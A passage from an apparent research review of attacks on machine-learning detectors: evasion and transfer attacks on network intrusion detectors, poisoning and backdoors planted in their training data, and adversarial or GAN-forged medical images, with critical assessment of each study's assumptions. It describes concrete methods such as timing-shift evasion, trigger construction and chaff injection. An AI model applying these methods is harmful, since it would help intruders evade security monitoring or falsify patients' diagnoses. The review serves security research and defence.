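| Neural network | Attacks detected | 100% | 50.1% | 89.6% | 86.1% |
| Convolutional network | Accuracy | 99.7% | 58.4% | 93.0% | 97.1% |
| Convolutional network | Attacks detected | 100% | 92.0% | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| Support vector machine | Accuracy | 99.8% | 15.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
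| Support vector machine | Attacks detected | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy is again a poor measure of evasion, because elShehaby and Matrawy altered the whole test set, including benign flows. Even when the attacker's knowledge was current, the convolutional network still detected 92% of malicious flows. Its accuracy collapsed because it also flagged about three quarters of the benign ones, so retraining this network mostly corrected false alarms. The ordinary neural network is a better test of evasion, since half the attacks got past it at first. Retraining helped a lot, but 10% to 14% of attacks still got through, although the model had missed almost no malicious flows before the attack.

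The support vector machine went from detecting nothing to detecting everything, and its accuracy under all three attacks returned to exactly its level without an attack. This is surprising because the model is linear and its new training sample still included earlier traffic, so one would expect its new weights to partly resemble the old ones. The result needs to be repeated on other data before anyone relies on it.

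The experiment covered only three days of one dataset of staged scenarios, and the models may have changed more overnight than they would in a company with steadier traffic. The dataset came with labels, but a company that retrains daily has to get each day's traffic labelled in time. If it retrains monthly instead, the attacker's knowledge lasts longer. The experiment changed only rows of features, so it didn't test altered packets.

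The attacker also didn't adapt to retraining. An attacker who expects retraining could look for a change that fools several past versions of the model, or move the input further into the benign region so that a small shift in the boundary doesn't matter. elShehaby and Matrawy also acknowledge that an update can let through an input that the old model caught.

elShehaby and Matrawy chose a powerful attacker and the simplest kind of retraining, reasoning that if retraining stops him, it should also help against weaker attackers. This doesn't follow for every weaker attacker. Changing the model most disrupts an attacker with full knowledge, because he tailors his changes to that exact model. As elShehaby and Matrawy point out, it doesn't hinder someone who pads blindly.

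### Transfer between detectors

Although a day's retraining can spoil an attack, Alatawi (2026) found in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* that switching to a completely different model often doesn't. She trained fifteen detectors on flows from several public datasets, covering 20 kinds of attack. She then used eight methods to alter malicious flows against one detector, a neural network that served as the surrogate, and tested all fifteen on the altered flows.

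Without any added defence, 41% of the altered attacks passed as normal on average. On a test set that mixed altered and unaltered attacks, the average share detected fell from 87% to 67%. The surrogate's share fell from 92% to 57%. A random forest fell almost as far, from 97% to 65%, although it works differently from the surrogate. But another neural network fell only from 91% to 80%, and LightGBM, which builds decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors, fell from 98% to 87%. Similarity to the surrogate therefore doesn't reliably predict which detector will fail, and an outsider usually doesn't know the target's design.

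The training data may explain why these changes worked on different kinds of model, while elShehaby and Matrawy's often failed against a newer version of the same model. Alatawi trained all fifteen detectors on the same flows, with the same features and scaling, so they may have learned similar boundaries. In elShehaby and Matrawy's retraining experiment, each version learned from a different sample. The two experiments also used different datasets and models, among other differences, so comparing them can't settle the question. But if this explanation is right, a surrogate's success depends mainly on having the target's data, which is among the hardest things for an outsider to get. Alatawi's attacker has all of it, while Adv-Bot assumed half. She also changed the scaled features directly, and describes the results as a test of the models rather than of attacks that someone could send.

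### Changing only the timing

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, 2026) describes the Phantom State attack, which needs neither measurements from the detector nor a surrogate. Ennaji and Benkhelifa had earlier worked on the side-channel attack. The new attack targets detectors for industrial networks, which connect sensors and controllers in places such as factories. These detectors often divide time into short windows and compute features for each. The attacker leaves the contents and order of his packets unchanged but sends some slightly earlier or later, so that they fall into a neighbouring window.

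Suppose each window lasts two seconds, as in the experiment, and a connection has packets at 0.4, 1.2 and 1.9 seconds. Delaying the last packet by 0.2 seconds moves it into the second window, leaving two packets in the first instead of three. It also changes the gaps between packets. The attack never shifts a packet by more than the connection's normal variation in timing, so very regular traffic hardly changes.

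Ennaji and colleagues tested three kinds of model on 14 categories of attack from two industrial datasets. They counted a success when a window that the detector had flagged no longer counted as malicious. When packets could move by up to one second, the success rates varied enormously:

- In the newer dataset, 85% to 96% of windows escaped for denial-of-service attacks from many machines, and 79% to 91% for those from a single source. Both were slow attacks that hold a server's connections open with few packets.
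- In the older dataset, the rates for denial of service, scanning and password guessing were all below 1.5%.
- For ransomware in the older dataset, the rate was 41% against a neural network but only about 6% against the two tree-based models. The neural network was already less accurate on this category, which may account for part of the difference.

The high success rates somewhat overstate how well the attacks escape detection. When a slow attack has only one packet in a window, moving it leaves the window empty, so the detector produces no record, and this is included in the main figure as a success. The packet still appears in the next window, where the detector may flag it. Ennaji and colleagues acknowledge the problem and also compute success for only the windows that still contain packets. Long attacks also give the detector many chances to raise an alert. Suppose an attack covers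 ten windows that would normally raise alerts, and each escapes 87% of the time, roughly the random forest's figure for attacks from many machines. If the windows were independent, the detector would still have about a 75% chance of raising at least one alert.

The attacker also needs to know how long the windows are and when they start. Ennaji and colleagues argue that the attacker can estimate the length, because common tools use only a few standard ones. The start is harder to guess. With two-second windows, an error of one second puts the guessed boundary in the middle of a real window. The researchers treat wrong guesses as a separate case.

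### What each attack assumes about its target

The published attacks share the label "black-box", but their assumptions differ more than the label suggests. Excluding the white-box attacks in the retraining experiment, the attacks make the following assumptions.

| Attack | Training data | Features | Feedback | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind padding | None | None | None | Larger packets happen to look more benign to the model |
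| Side-channel probing | None | Inferred from the detector's load and delays | Indirect | The attacker can measure the load, and it reflects what the model responds to |
| Adv-Bot | Half | Durations, packet counts and byte counts matter to the model | None | The surrogates resemble the target |
| Alatawi's transfer test | All | All, with their scaling | None | The attacker can set the model's inputs directly |
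| Phantom State | None | The detector uses timed windows, whose length and start he can estimate | None | His attack spans several windows, with packets near the boundaries |

Padding and timing changes require the least from an attacker, and anyone who controls the sending machine can make them. Whether they work depends on the detector's features and the kind of attack, and the attacker can't test either change on the target before using it. That matters less to a criminal who sends the same traffic to hundreds of companies and needs only a few of them to miss it. A change that might make the attacker easier to detect is a bad risk for an intruder who has spent months getting into one particular network.

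## Poisoning an intrusion detector's training data

By poisoning a detector's training data, an attacker can influence how it will classify his traffic instead of having to guess, as he would when evading a finished model. But his material has to get into the training data, remain there after cleaning, and end up with a label that suits his purpose.

### From captured packets to a training set

A company that trains its own detector records packets at chosen points in its network. A feature extractor turns the recordings into rows, and engineers clean the rows before training, which can remove many of them. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, found that about 41% of the rows in N-BaIoT, a public dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, were exact duplicates, and deleted them. An attacker who sends the same flow ten thousand times may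 therefore contribute only one row.

A classifier also needs labels. The company often labels everyday traffic as benign by default if nothing has flagged it. An anomaly detector learns from normal traffic alone, so its operator only has to keep attacks out of the training data. *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) describes a detector whose operator retrains it every week on the previous week's traffic, after removing whatever the current version flagged.

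When a company trains an intrusion detector on its own network traffic, anyone can add to the training data by sending traffic to the company's public servers. An intruder who controls an employee's computer can also add to the traffic that the company assumes is normal. Neither attacker can delete other people's traffic or choose how his own is labeled. If the company also trains on recordings from elsewhere, such as public datasets, an attacker can offer it an edited recording. To change the rows or labels in the company's own data, he needs access to the stored dataset. Researchers tend to describe all of these attacks by the percentage of training data poisoned, although poisoning 0.1% of the data might take one attacker weeks of sending traffic and another a few minutes of editing.

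### A backdoor planted by sending traffic

Severi, Boboila and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Network Flow Classifiers*, studied an attacker who can only add connections. The attacker wants malware traffic to pass as benign whenever it contains his trigger. The detectors use logs from Zeek, a common monitoring tool that writes one line per connection. Each training row summarises the connections of one internal machine on one destination port during 30 seconds. It counts connections by protocol and by how they ended, and gives the sum, minimum and maximum of their packets, bytes and durations.

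The attacker first finds out which features matter most. One method, SHAP, estimates how much each feature contributes to the detector's classifications, but it requires many queries to the detector, which are hard for an outsider to make. The attacker can instead train a decision tree on his own labelled data and see which features best separate malicious rows from benign ones. On average, SHAP worked no better than the decision tree, so he does not need the queries. He keeps the eight most important features.

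For each of the eight features, the attacker picks a high value, one that only about 5% of the malicious rows exceed. High values suit him because he can add traffic but can't remove any. For example, he can raise a row's count from 5 connections to 40 by making 35 more. He then searches his malware logs for the real row closest to those eight values, and for a run of consecutive connections that produces it. He uses this run as the trigger, and because its connections occurred in that order, their timing and dependencies are mostly sound. A machine under his control makes the same connections during the training period, and the resulting rows enter the dataset as benign. Later, the malware makes the same connections again while it attacks.

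Severi and colleagues tested this on recordings of a botnet called Neris in a university network, about nine million connections in all. They poisoned detectors built with gradient boosting, the tree-based method that LightGBM also uses. With 0.1% of the training rows poisoned, up to 70% of the malicious test rows that carried the trigger passed as benign, and with 1% poisoned, up to 95% did. A neural network was generally harder to poison. On traffic without the trigger, the detectors' F1 score, which combines precision with the share of attacks detected, changed by less than 0.037 on average, so an operator who tested the model in the usual way would probably not notice the poisoning.

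An intruder could reach a rate of 0.1% with one infected computer. In a company with 1,000 equally busy machines, each supplies 0.1% of the rows, so the intruder would have to run the trigger on the infected one almost all the time. A rate of 1% would take ten machines.

The attack's success also depends on the detector's features, which an outsider can't choose. When Severi and colleagues replaced the counts and sums with features from an auto-encoder, a neural network that learns its own compressed description of the traffic, the success rate at 1% poisoning fell to 7%. At 10% poisoning it was still only 63%, even though the trigger now made up 50 of the 100 connections in each block that the detector examined.

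The data the attacker needs is harder to get. In the experiment, he had 15% of the final recording period, correctly labelled, while the detector's builders trained on the two earlier periods from the same network. A botnet's operator has plenty of his own malicious traffic, but to get benign traffic from the target's network he must already have been recording there.

A clean-label attack also depends on the defender labelling the poisoned rows benign. This could fail because the trigger, in its basic form, consists of connections copied from malware. Severi and colleagues inserted the trigger into benign rows of the dataset, which kept their label. In a company, an older signature rule might recognise one of the connections, and an analyst might then mark the row as malicious. Training on that row would teach the model to associate the trigger with malicious traffic, the opposite of what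 the attacker wants.

Severi and colleagues tried to make the trigger less conspicuous by removing unnecessary connections, or by generating new ones with values typical of benign traffic. A standard anomaly detector barely separated the poisoned rows from the rest. But the test didn't include signature rules or analysts, and the researchers acknowledge that some generated connections might violate the rules of TCP.

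### Poisoned recordings and edited rows

In *PCAP-Backdoor* (Chathoth and Lee, 2025), the attacker captures packets from a device he controls, inserts short bursts of extra packets and supplies the file as benign training data. He doesn't know the model's design and can't alter the feature extractor, but he knows which features it computes. The victim gets its examples of malicious traffic from a trusted source. To use the backdoor, the attacker sends the same bursts during an attack. The bursts go to a different destination, so they needn't interfere with the attack, but they still change the statistics that the detector keeps for the sending machine.

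Chathoth and Lee used recordings from an industrial control system and from a network of household-type devices, and in most tests they poisoned the traffic of a single device. In the abstract they claim success with 1% or less of the training data, but their main results are for 2%. At that level, the share of triggered attacks that passed as benign ranged from 39% for the Mirai botnet to 98% for a flood of industrial control messages. For comparison, they relabelled malicious rows as benign, without any trigger, until every attack passed, which required changing between 15% and 80% of the labels, depending on the attack. These percentages are not directly comparable with the 2%, because relabelling had to make the model miss ordinary attacks, while the backdoor only had to work on attacks with the extra packets.

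Those extra packets might also have helped the attacks evade the detector even without poisoning. Han and colleagues got attacks past a detector with nearly the same features by adding packets and changing the timing. Chathoth and Lee don't report how often an unpoisoned model misses the triggered attacks, so it is unclear how much the backdoor contributed.

How the victim gathers training data determines whether anyone could plant this backdoor. A company that records only its own network wouldn't accept a data file from a stranger. An intruder could still poison the data by making one of the company's devices send the bursts, but one device among thousands supplies a much smaller share of the data than one of the nine in the device dataset.

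Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, report effective backdoors at much lower poisoning rates, starting from 0.001% of the training data. They changed one or two feature values in rows of CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the dataset from the retraining experiment, and trained a neural network on the result. Their results for password guessing show how fast success rises with the amount of poison. The middle column converts the percentages to counts for a training set of ten million flows.

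| Share of training data poisoned | Rows in ten million | Triggered attacks that pass as benign |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 100 | 28% |
| 0.002% | 200 | 79% |
| 0.005% | 500 | 100% |

At a poisoning level of 0.001%, most of the triggered password-guessing flows still raised an alert. Other triggers worked better, including one that combined the packet rate of the whole flow with the rate of the attacker's own packets. Its success rate averaged close to 100% even at the lowest poisoning levels tested. Among single features, those based on timing worked best.

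These numbers assume an attacker who can write to the dataset. Spelter and colleagues assume "limited control" over the training data and no access to the model's internals, but they generated no network packets. One of their most effective triggers is the total time between the packets that the victim sends back, which an attacker can influence but can't set. Another experiment changes only a flow's duration. As the 10-packet example showed, a different duration also means a different packet rate, so the altered row may describe traffic that can't exist. The paper doesn't state whether the altered rows kept their original labels. If the researchers relabelled malicious rows as benign, the attacker would need control of the labels too.

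The model was also easy to fool by changing features that had not been poisoned. In one test, Spelter and colleagues poisoned one feature, the rate of packets from the victim, and then searched for the smallest change to any single feature that would make most attacks look benign. Twenty other features ranked ahead of the poisoned one. For the top four, a much smaller change was enough to get about 80% of attacks through. The poisoning did have an effect, as the rise from 28% to 100% shows, but an attacker who can set features freely has little need for a backdoor in such a model.

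### Shifting an anomaly detector's idea of normal

Poisoning an anomaly detector doesn't require a label, because everything the operator doesn't remove counts as normal. Rubinstein and colleagues attacked a detector that watches for floods crossing an internet provider's backbone, the main links between its cities. Every five minutes it receives the volume of traffic on each link. These volumes rise and fall together in a few regular patterns, which the detector finds with principal component analysis, a method that picks out the directions in which data vary most. It splits each measurement $y$, taken relative to the average, into a part that follows those patterns and a remainder:

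$$y = y_{\text{normal}} + y_{\text{rest}}, \qquad \text{alert if } \|y_{\text{rest}}\|^2 > Q .$$

A flood on one route doesn't follow the usual patterns, so most of it ends up in the remainder, which then exceeds the threshold $Q$. To prevent this, the attacker adds junk traffic, called chaff, to that route during the training week. The chaff makes the volume there vary more, and the detector learns the variation as a normal pattern.

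Suppose a network has two links, and traffic varies a lot on the first and hardly at all on the second, so the detector's only normal direction is $(1, 0)$. A flood of 10 units on the second link is $(0, 10)$. All of it falls in the remainder, whose squared length of 100 exceeds the threshold $Q = 60$, so the detector raises an alert. Now suppose the attacker has added chaff to the second link that rises and falls exactly with the traffic on the first. The normal direction becomes $(1, 1)$, and the same flood splits into a normal part $(5, 5)$ and a remainder $(-5, 5)$. The remainder's squared length is now 50, so the detector raises no alert if the threshold hasn't changed.

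In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) measured the effect of poisoning on traffic data from Abilene, a US research network. Without poisoning, the detector missed 4% of floods. The attacker watched the traffic volume at the point where the flood would enter and added junk traffic when the volume was already high. Adding an average of 4% to the traffic on the links along the flood's route doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%.

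Poisoning was more effective when spread over several weeks. In what Rubinstein and colleagues call a Boiling Frog attack, the attacker begins with a little chaff and adds more each week. When traffic grew by 5% a week for three weeks, the attacker's chance of evading the detector reached 50%. The operator's filter contributes to this because it uses the current model to decide which traffic to remove before training the next one. If the first week's chaff is small enough to pass, it shifts the model slightly, and the operator then uses the shifted model to filter the second week's larger amount.

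This attacker is more plausible than one who edits rows of the training data. He needs to know what kind of detector the provider uses and to control a router or customers' machines where the traffic enters, but he doesn't need access to the detector or its data. The method suits floods, which are a matter of volume, but wouldn't help hide a single break-in. The detector was vulnerable partly because it relied on variance, which a few extreme values can inflate. ANTIDOTE, the replacement that Rubinstein and colleagues built, measures spread around the median instead. Poisoning had little effect on it, and it performed about as well as the original on clean data.

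How far an attacker can shift such a model also depends on the constraints he faces. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* analyses a simpler detector, which tracks the centre of recent traffic and flags anything too far from it. An attacker can drag the centre towards his planned attack by sending points just inside the threshold. He succeeds if he is unconstrained, but a cap on his share of the traffic, for example, can firmly limit how far the centre moves.

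### Poison from a participating device

Makers of connected devices may not want to collect their customers' traffic in one place, so they can use federated learning. Each device or site trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the changed parameters to a central server, which combines them into a shared model. An attacker who controls one participant controls its data and labels, and can also make up the parameters it sends. If the server takes a plain average of 100 participants' updates, one participant can cancel out the rest by sending an update a hundred times too large. Servers can look for such outliers, and Spelter and colleagues cite a 2022 proposal by Zhang and colleagues to do this for network detectors.

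Subtler updates are harder to reject. F-Secure's *Poisoning attacks in a distributed learning environment* describes a subtle attack on a shared model of which programs on a computer normally start which others. The model treats the rarest pairs as suspicious, so the attacker, as a participant, reports invented pairs that are even rarer. If the system flags the rarest 1% of 1,000 pairs, twenty invented pairs would fill all the flagged places, and the system would no longer flag the pair that the attacker plans to use. The example concerns activity on computers, but a network detector that ranks connections by rarity would have the same weakness if participants could report connections that never happened.

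### Poisoning a model that doesn't retrain

An attacker can poison a tabular foundation model, which has already learned from many tables, by altering its context instead of its original training data. The context is a set of labelled rows that the user supplies along with the new rows to classify. The model predicts from those examples without further training, so a company could update its detector by replacing a file of a few thousand flows. Anyone who can edit that file can change the detector's behaviour at once.

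Nassiri and colleagues tested two of these models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, with contexts of 2,000 rows. In one attack, the attacker could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled flows went into the context. He picked those closest to the opposite class, hoping to blur the boundary between the classes. Even when such flows made up 20% of the context, accuracy didn't fall systematically, and it also held up on the hardest test rows. They tested only this way of choosing flows, and warn against concluding that selection is harmless in general.

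The researchers set a few features in some rows to an extreme value, ten standard deviations above the mean, and labelled those rows benign. With 10 such rows among the 2,000, the models classified between 96% and 100% of malicious flows with the same extreme values as benign, depending on the model and dataset. A conventional model trained on clean rows caught every attack with these values, which suggests that the values alone didn't disguise the attacks. Relabelling malicious rows as benign without changing their features did much less harm. When the share of relabelled rows reached 20%, TabICL's accuracy fell to 88% on one dataset and 87% on the other, while TabPFN-2.5's stayed at about 99%.

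Ten rows is 0.5% of this context, a far higher percentage than the 0.001% in the study of edited training data. It is still fewer rows than 0.001% of a ten-million-row dataset, which would be 100. The attacker's main obstacle is getting the access to change both the features and the labels. A simple check for values outside the normal range would probably also catch a trigger this extreme.

### What retraining gives an attacker

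In a study by elShehaby and Matrawy, daily retraining spoiled most evasion attacks built on the previous day's model. But each round of retraining also takes in new traffic, some of which may come from an attacker trying to poison the model. Like an attacker trying to evade detection, the poisoner gets no confirmation of success, and can test a backdoor only by attacking.

How long poison lasts depends on how much old data the operator keeps. If he pools everything, as elShehaby and Matrawy did, rows planted on one day stay in the pool but make up a shrinking part of it. Poison that was 1% of the first day's data is 0.1% after ten equally busy days. By Severi and colleagues' figures, that can still be enough for a backdoor to work more often than not. If the operator keeps only the last week, the poison disappears after a week, but new poison counts for more. An attacker who sends traffic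 for one day contributes a seventh of what he could to a week's data, but only a 365th of what he could to a year's.

An operator could also retrain every day, but only on traffic that is at least a month old. The model would keep changing, which would make it harder to evade, and analysts would have a month to find an infected machine and delete its rows. However, concept drift would make the detector less accurate on current traffic.

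## Altering medical images

To alter a medical image, an attacker mainly needs access to the file. The effect he can achieve depends on where along the file's route he changes the image and on whether a radiologist also looks at the altered version.

### From the scanner to the reader

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) maps the route a scan usually takes. A technician runs the CT scanner from a workstation, typically a Windows PC, which sends each scan to the hospital's picture archive. Radiologists open the scans on a workstation in their department, and sometimes on a home computer or phone. The hospital can't isolate the archive completely, because doctors in other departments need the images, and an assistant enters appointments from a computer that also receives email. Someone could also change an image on the model's server or, in some countries, at an insurer.

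| Place | Who could change an image there | Images within reach | Who receives the altered version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera or scanner | Whoever takes the image | Those they take | Model and radiologist |
| Scanner's workstation, or its link to the archive | Technicians, service engineers, an intruder in the building | All from that scanner | Model and radiologist |
| Archive | Administrators, or an intruder with their rights | All stored scans | Model and radiologist |
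| Copy sent to the model | Whoever controls the link or the model's server | Those the model reads | Model only |
| Radiologist's computer | Malware in the viewing program | Those she opens | Radiologist only |
| Insurance claim | The doctor or clinic that files it | Their own patients' | The insurer's model, and an auditor if there is one |

If the model gets its own copy of an image, an attacker who alters only that copy can make crude changes, since the radiologist still sees the original. Malware in the radiologist's viewing program alters the displayed image but leaves the model's input intact, so a disagreement between the radiologist and the model might expose it.

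With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues tested the link between scanner and archive. They went in at night, when the cleaning staff opened the doors, and took 30 seconds to attach a small computer to the CT scanner's network connection. They could then control the computer from the waiting room, about 20 metres away. When they scanned a medical dummy, the computer captured the images in readable form, even from a connection that was supposed to encrypt them. Within 10 minutes they also had the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff. The archive's software supplier, which had over 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals didn't encrypt this traffic.

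This is good evidence that an intruder in the building could have reached every scan from that machine. But the test took place at only one hospital, and no radiologist there read an altered scan. According to the paper's abstract, the researchers both intercepted and manipulated scans on the network, but the paper's account of the test details only the interception.

Mirsky and colleagues found 1,849 image servers and 842 archive servers exposed to the internet, where they could be reached without entering a building. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, cite an investigation that found more than 45 million medical images open to anyone, on over 2,000 servers in 67 countries. Both counts are several years old, and a server that lets strangers view images doesn't necessarily let them change any.

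### Perturbations that fool only the model

An imperceptible perturbation changes the model's output, but a person can still see from the image whether the disease is present. Finlayson, Chung and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, tested such perturbations on three classifiers, which detected diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and melanoma in photographs of skin. They used projected gradient descent, the multi-step attack from the detector-retraining experiment, first on the target model and then on a surrogate with the same design. They also computed adversarial patches, which are visible, sticker-like images that work on any picture to which the attacker adds them. For comparison, they pasted in ordinary patches made from the images that the model most confidently assigned to the wrong class.

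| Accuracy of the model | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Perturbation built on the target | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perturbation built on a surrogate | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Adversarial patch built on a surrogate | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |

The ordinary patches did much less damage, so covering part of the picture doesn't explain the collapse. The surrogate results are harder to apply to a hospital because, as Bortsova and colleagues point out, this and the other early studies trained the surrogate on the same data as the target. An attacker couldn't do that if the hospital's data were private.

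An attacker who has the model can make it misclassify most images with very small changes. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) changed each pixel by at most 0.004. If pixels run from 0 to 1, that is about one step on the 256-level grey scale of an ordinary image file. Accuracy in recognising cancer fell from 75.4% to 25.6% on chest CT, from 76.4% to 23.9% on mammograms and from 92.4% to 7.65% on brain MRI. With two possible answers and balanced classes, guessing would have been right about 50% of the time.

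Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) argue in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* that a radiologist could easily catch this kind of attack, because the model's answer contradicts what she sees. This argument holds for clear cases that she reads. It is weaker for borderline cases, on which specialists already disagree, and it fails when no clinician looks at the image. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first system that diagnoses from images without a clinician's input.

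An insurer's automated check may also process an image without anyone looking at it. *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019) starts from how American doctors already deal with such checks. Doctors earn more when insurers approve more, so insurers run claims through automated fraud detectors, and doctors adjust their claims to get past them. Some upcode, billing for a more expensive service than the one they provided. Other adjustments are harder to condemn. The Endocrine Society's website advised doctors not to bill for metabolic syndrome in patients with obesity, because insurers were likely to reject that combination, and to list the component diseases instead. Every code on such a claim is true, but the doctor chose the codes for their effect on the insurer's decision.

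Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues expected the same behaviour to spread to images. If an insurer paid for the removal of a mole only when a model rated its photograph as melanoma, a dishonest dermatologist might first send photographs of other patients' moles. If the insurer began checking that each photograph came from the right patient, he could add imperceptible perturbations to genuine photographs instead. Or he could photograph the mole from an angle that makes the model rate it as melanoma, which is hard to call fraud because there is no single correct angle. These were predictions, and their article says that nobody had yet found a sophisticated adversarial attack in health care.

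### Forged findings that deceive the radiologist too

Mirsky and colleagues changed what CT scans appear to show by using a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of neural networks in which one produces images and the other is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Their software cuts a small cube out of a scan, blanks its centre, and uses the first network to fill the gap with an image that matches the surrounding tissue. One version, trained on real nodules 10 to 16 mm across, adds signs of cancer, and the other, trained on tiny benign nodules, removes those signs. The training scans came from a free public dataset.

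Three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, each read 80 complete lung scans without knowing that some were forgeries. Cancer had been added to 30 of the scans and removed from another 30. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 99% of the scans with additions and missed it in 94% of those with removals, although the individual readings in the paper's table give 90% for the removals. A prize-winning screening model reported cancer in every scan with an added nodule and missed it in at least 26 of the 30 scans with removals. The radiologists agreed that about a third of the added cancers called for an immediate biopsy or surgery.

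The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, ten of them forged. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the added cancers and 87% of the removals. Each percentage is based on only 15 readings. The paper reports slightly higher averages of 70% and 90%, which are consistent with the radiologists' rates only if the software is counted as a fourth reader.

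Zhou and colleagues did a similar experiment on mammograms from 1,284 women. They used a GAN to insert or remove cancerous tissue, and 69.1% of the altered images fooled a model that had classified the originals correctly. Removal fooled the model in 42 of 44 cases and insertion in 209 of 319. The model's bias toward negative results may explain part of the difference, since it had missed 30 of the 74 cancers in the original images.

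Five breast-imaging specialists then judged whether each of 436 images, half of them altered, was real. They recognised between 29% and 71% of the fakes. The best reader also accepted 94% of the real images, but the least experienced was right only 53% of the time overall. A training session that showed real and altered versions side by side had mixed results. One reader's detection rate rose from 51% to 65%, but her acceptance of real images fell from 65% to 49%.

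Even the best reader would be unreliable at detecting forgeries in a clinic, where they are presumably rare. If one image in 10,000 were fake, she would wrongly flag about 600 real images for every fake one, and would miss nearly a third of the fakes.

The radiologists in the CT experiment made diagnoses, so their errors show directly how a forgery could affect care. The mammography readers judged only whether images were authentic, and they saw them at reduced resolution. A reader who accepts a fake as real might still have doubts about the diagnosis. Both experiments used image generators that are now old, and newer ones may produce more convincing forgeries. However, a radiologist who has the patient's earlier scans and notes may catch more forgeries.

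### Attacking a model without a copy of it

An attacker who forges a realistic enough finding doesn't need to know anything about the hospital's model. Computing a perturbation does require such knowledge, so an outsider usually has to use a surrogate model. Bortsova and colleagues studied what makes perturbations computed on a surrogate fool the target model, using retinal photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes. They assumed the attacker can't query the target at all, which they consider the most realistic case in medicine.

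The first factor was pretraining. Developers of medical models often start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, and then train it further (fine-tune it) on medical images. Bortsova and colleagues compared such models with ones that started from random parameters. Pretraining could dramatically increase transfer, even between different designs, and the increase was larger when pretraining improved a model's accuracy more. The second factor was training data. Attacks worked considerably less well when the surrogate and target were trained on different images, and a difference in design weakened them further. This fits the network experiments, in which the most successful surrogate attack assumed that the attacker had the target's own data.

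A hospital that fine-tunes a publicly released medical model may make an attacker's work easier, because the attacker can download the same model and fine-tune it on public scans. The resulting surrogate will share much of what the hospital's version learned, though the hospital's private data still give some protection. If the hospital uses the public model unchanged, the attacker has the target itself and needs no surrogate.

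Attackers can also avoid computing a new change for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools a model on most of the images to which someone adds it. If $C(x)$ is the model's answer for image $x$ and $\rho$ is the pattern, its fooling rate over a set of images $X$ is

$$R_f = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} I\big(C(x+\rho)\neq C(x)\big), \qquad \|\rho\|_p \le \xi ,$$

where $I$ is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it doesn't, and $\xi$ limits the pattern's size. In a hospital, this would let an attacker prepare the pattern in advance and add it to scans that he has never seen. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, found that seven model designs were vulnerable on skin, retinal and chest images.

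The usual method computes the pattern from the model's training images, but keeping medical images private does not prevent the attack. *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* (Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto, 2022) used 100,000 everyday photographs instead. With a pattern about 4% as large as an average image, the fooling rate on one common design was about 80% for skin lesions and 50% for chest X-rays. For retinal scans, it was 40% to 60% with the pattern limited to 8% on a different measure of size.

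For the chest images, a fooling rate near 50% means that the model missed most of the pneumonia. Half the test images showed pneumonia, and the pattern made the model classify most images as normal, so its answers could change on only about half of them.

Patterns made from medical images worked even better than those made from everyday photographs, and training a model from random parameters reduced the danger but did not remove it. Minagi and colleagues computed each pattern on the target model, so an attacker using their method would still need access to that model, though not to patients' images. Bortsova and colleagues' results suggest that whether everyday photographs and a surrogate model are enough depends on how closely the surrogate matches the target.

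Researchers have recently tried to improve transfer and concealment together. Earlier studies had found that smaller perturbations can fool a model on medical images than on everyday photographs, but that software detects them more easily, partly because they spread over areas away from the disease. In *LatAtk*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) confine the perturbation to the lesion. One network outlines the lesion, and another computes a perturbation that disrupts the features a surrogate model relies on while preserving the image's texture. They report better attack success, transfer and concealment than earlier methods.

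Li and colleagues tested their attack on public datasets of skin lesions and retinal photographs. The results extend the older findings to a more selective attack, but they are limited evidence about the products hospitals now use to read CT scans or X-rays. A supplier's private training data, preprocessing and any checks on incoming files could make the attack less likely to transfer to its product, and tests on public benchmarks don't reproduce these conditions.

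### Swapping or deleting the scan instead

Someone who can overwrite a file in the archive could also delete it or replace it with another patient's scan. Neither requires machine learning, and either would be enough for some purposes. Deleting scans disrupts a hospital immediately, and a sick person's scan may frighten a healthy patient as much as a forged nodule would.

Swapping in another person's image leaves more to notice than a perturbation or a forgery confined to a small area, both of which leave the rest of the patient's anatomy in place. Finlayson and colleagues point out in their preprint that retinal images, X-rays and skin photographs can be as individual as fingerprints, so software could compare a new image with the patient's earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues add that a radiologist could spot a swapped image from the patient's history. Both arguments are plausible, but neither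 group tested how often anyone catches a swap, and a new patient may have no earlier images to compare.

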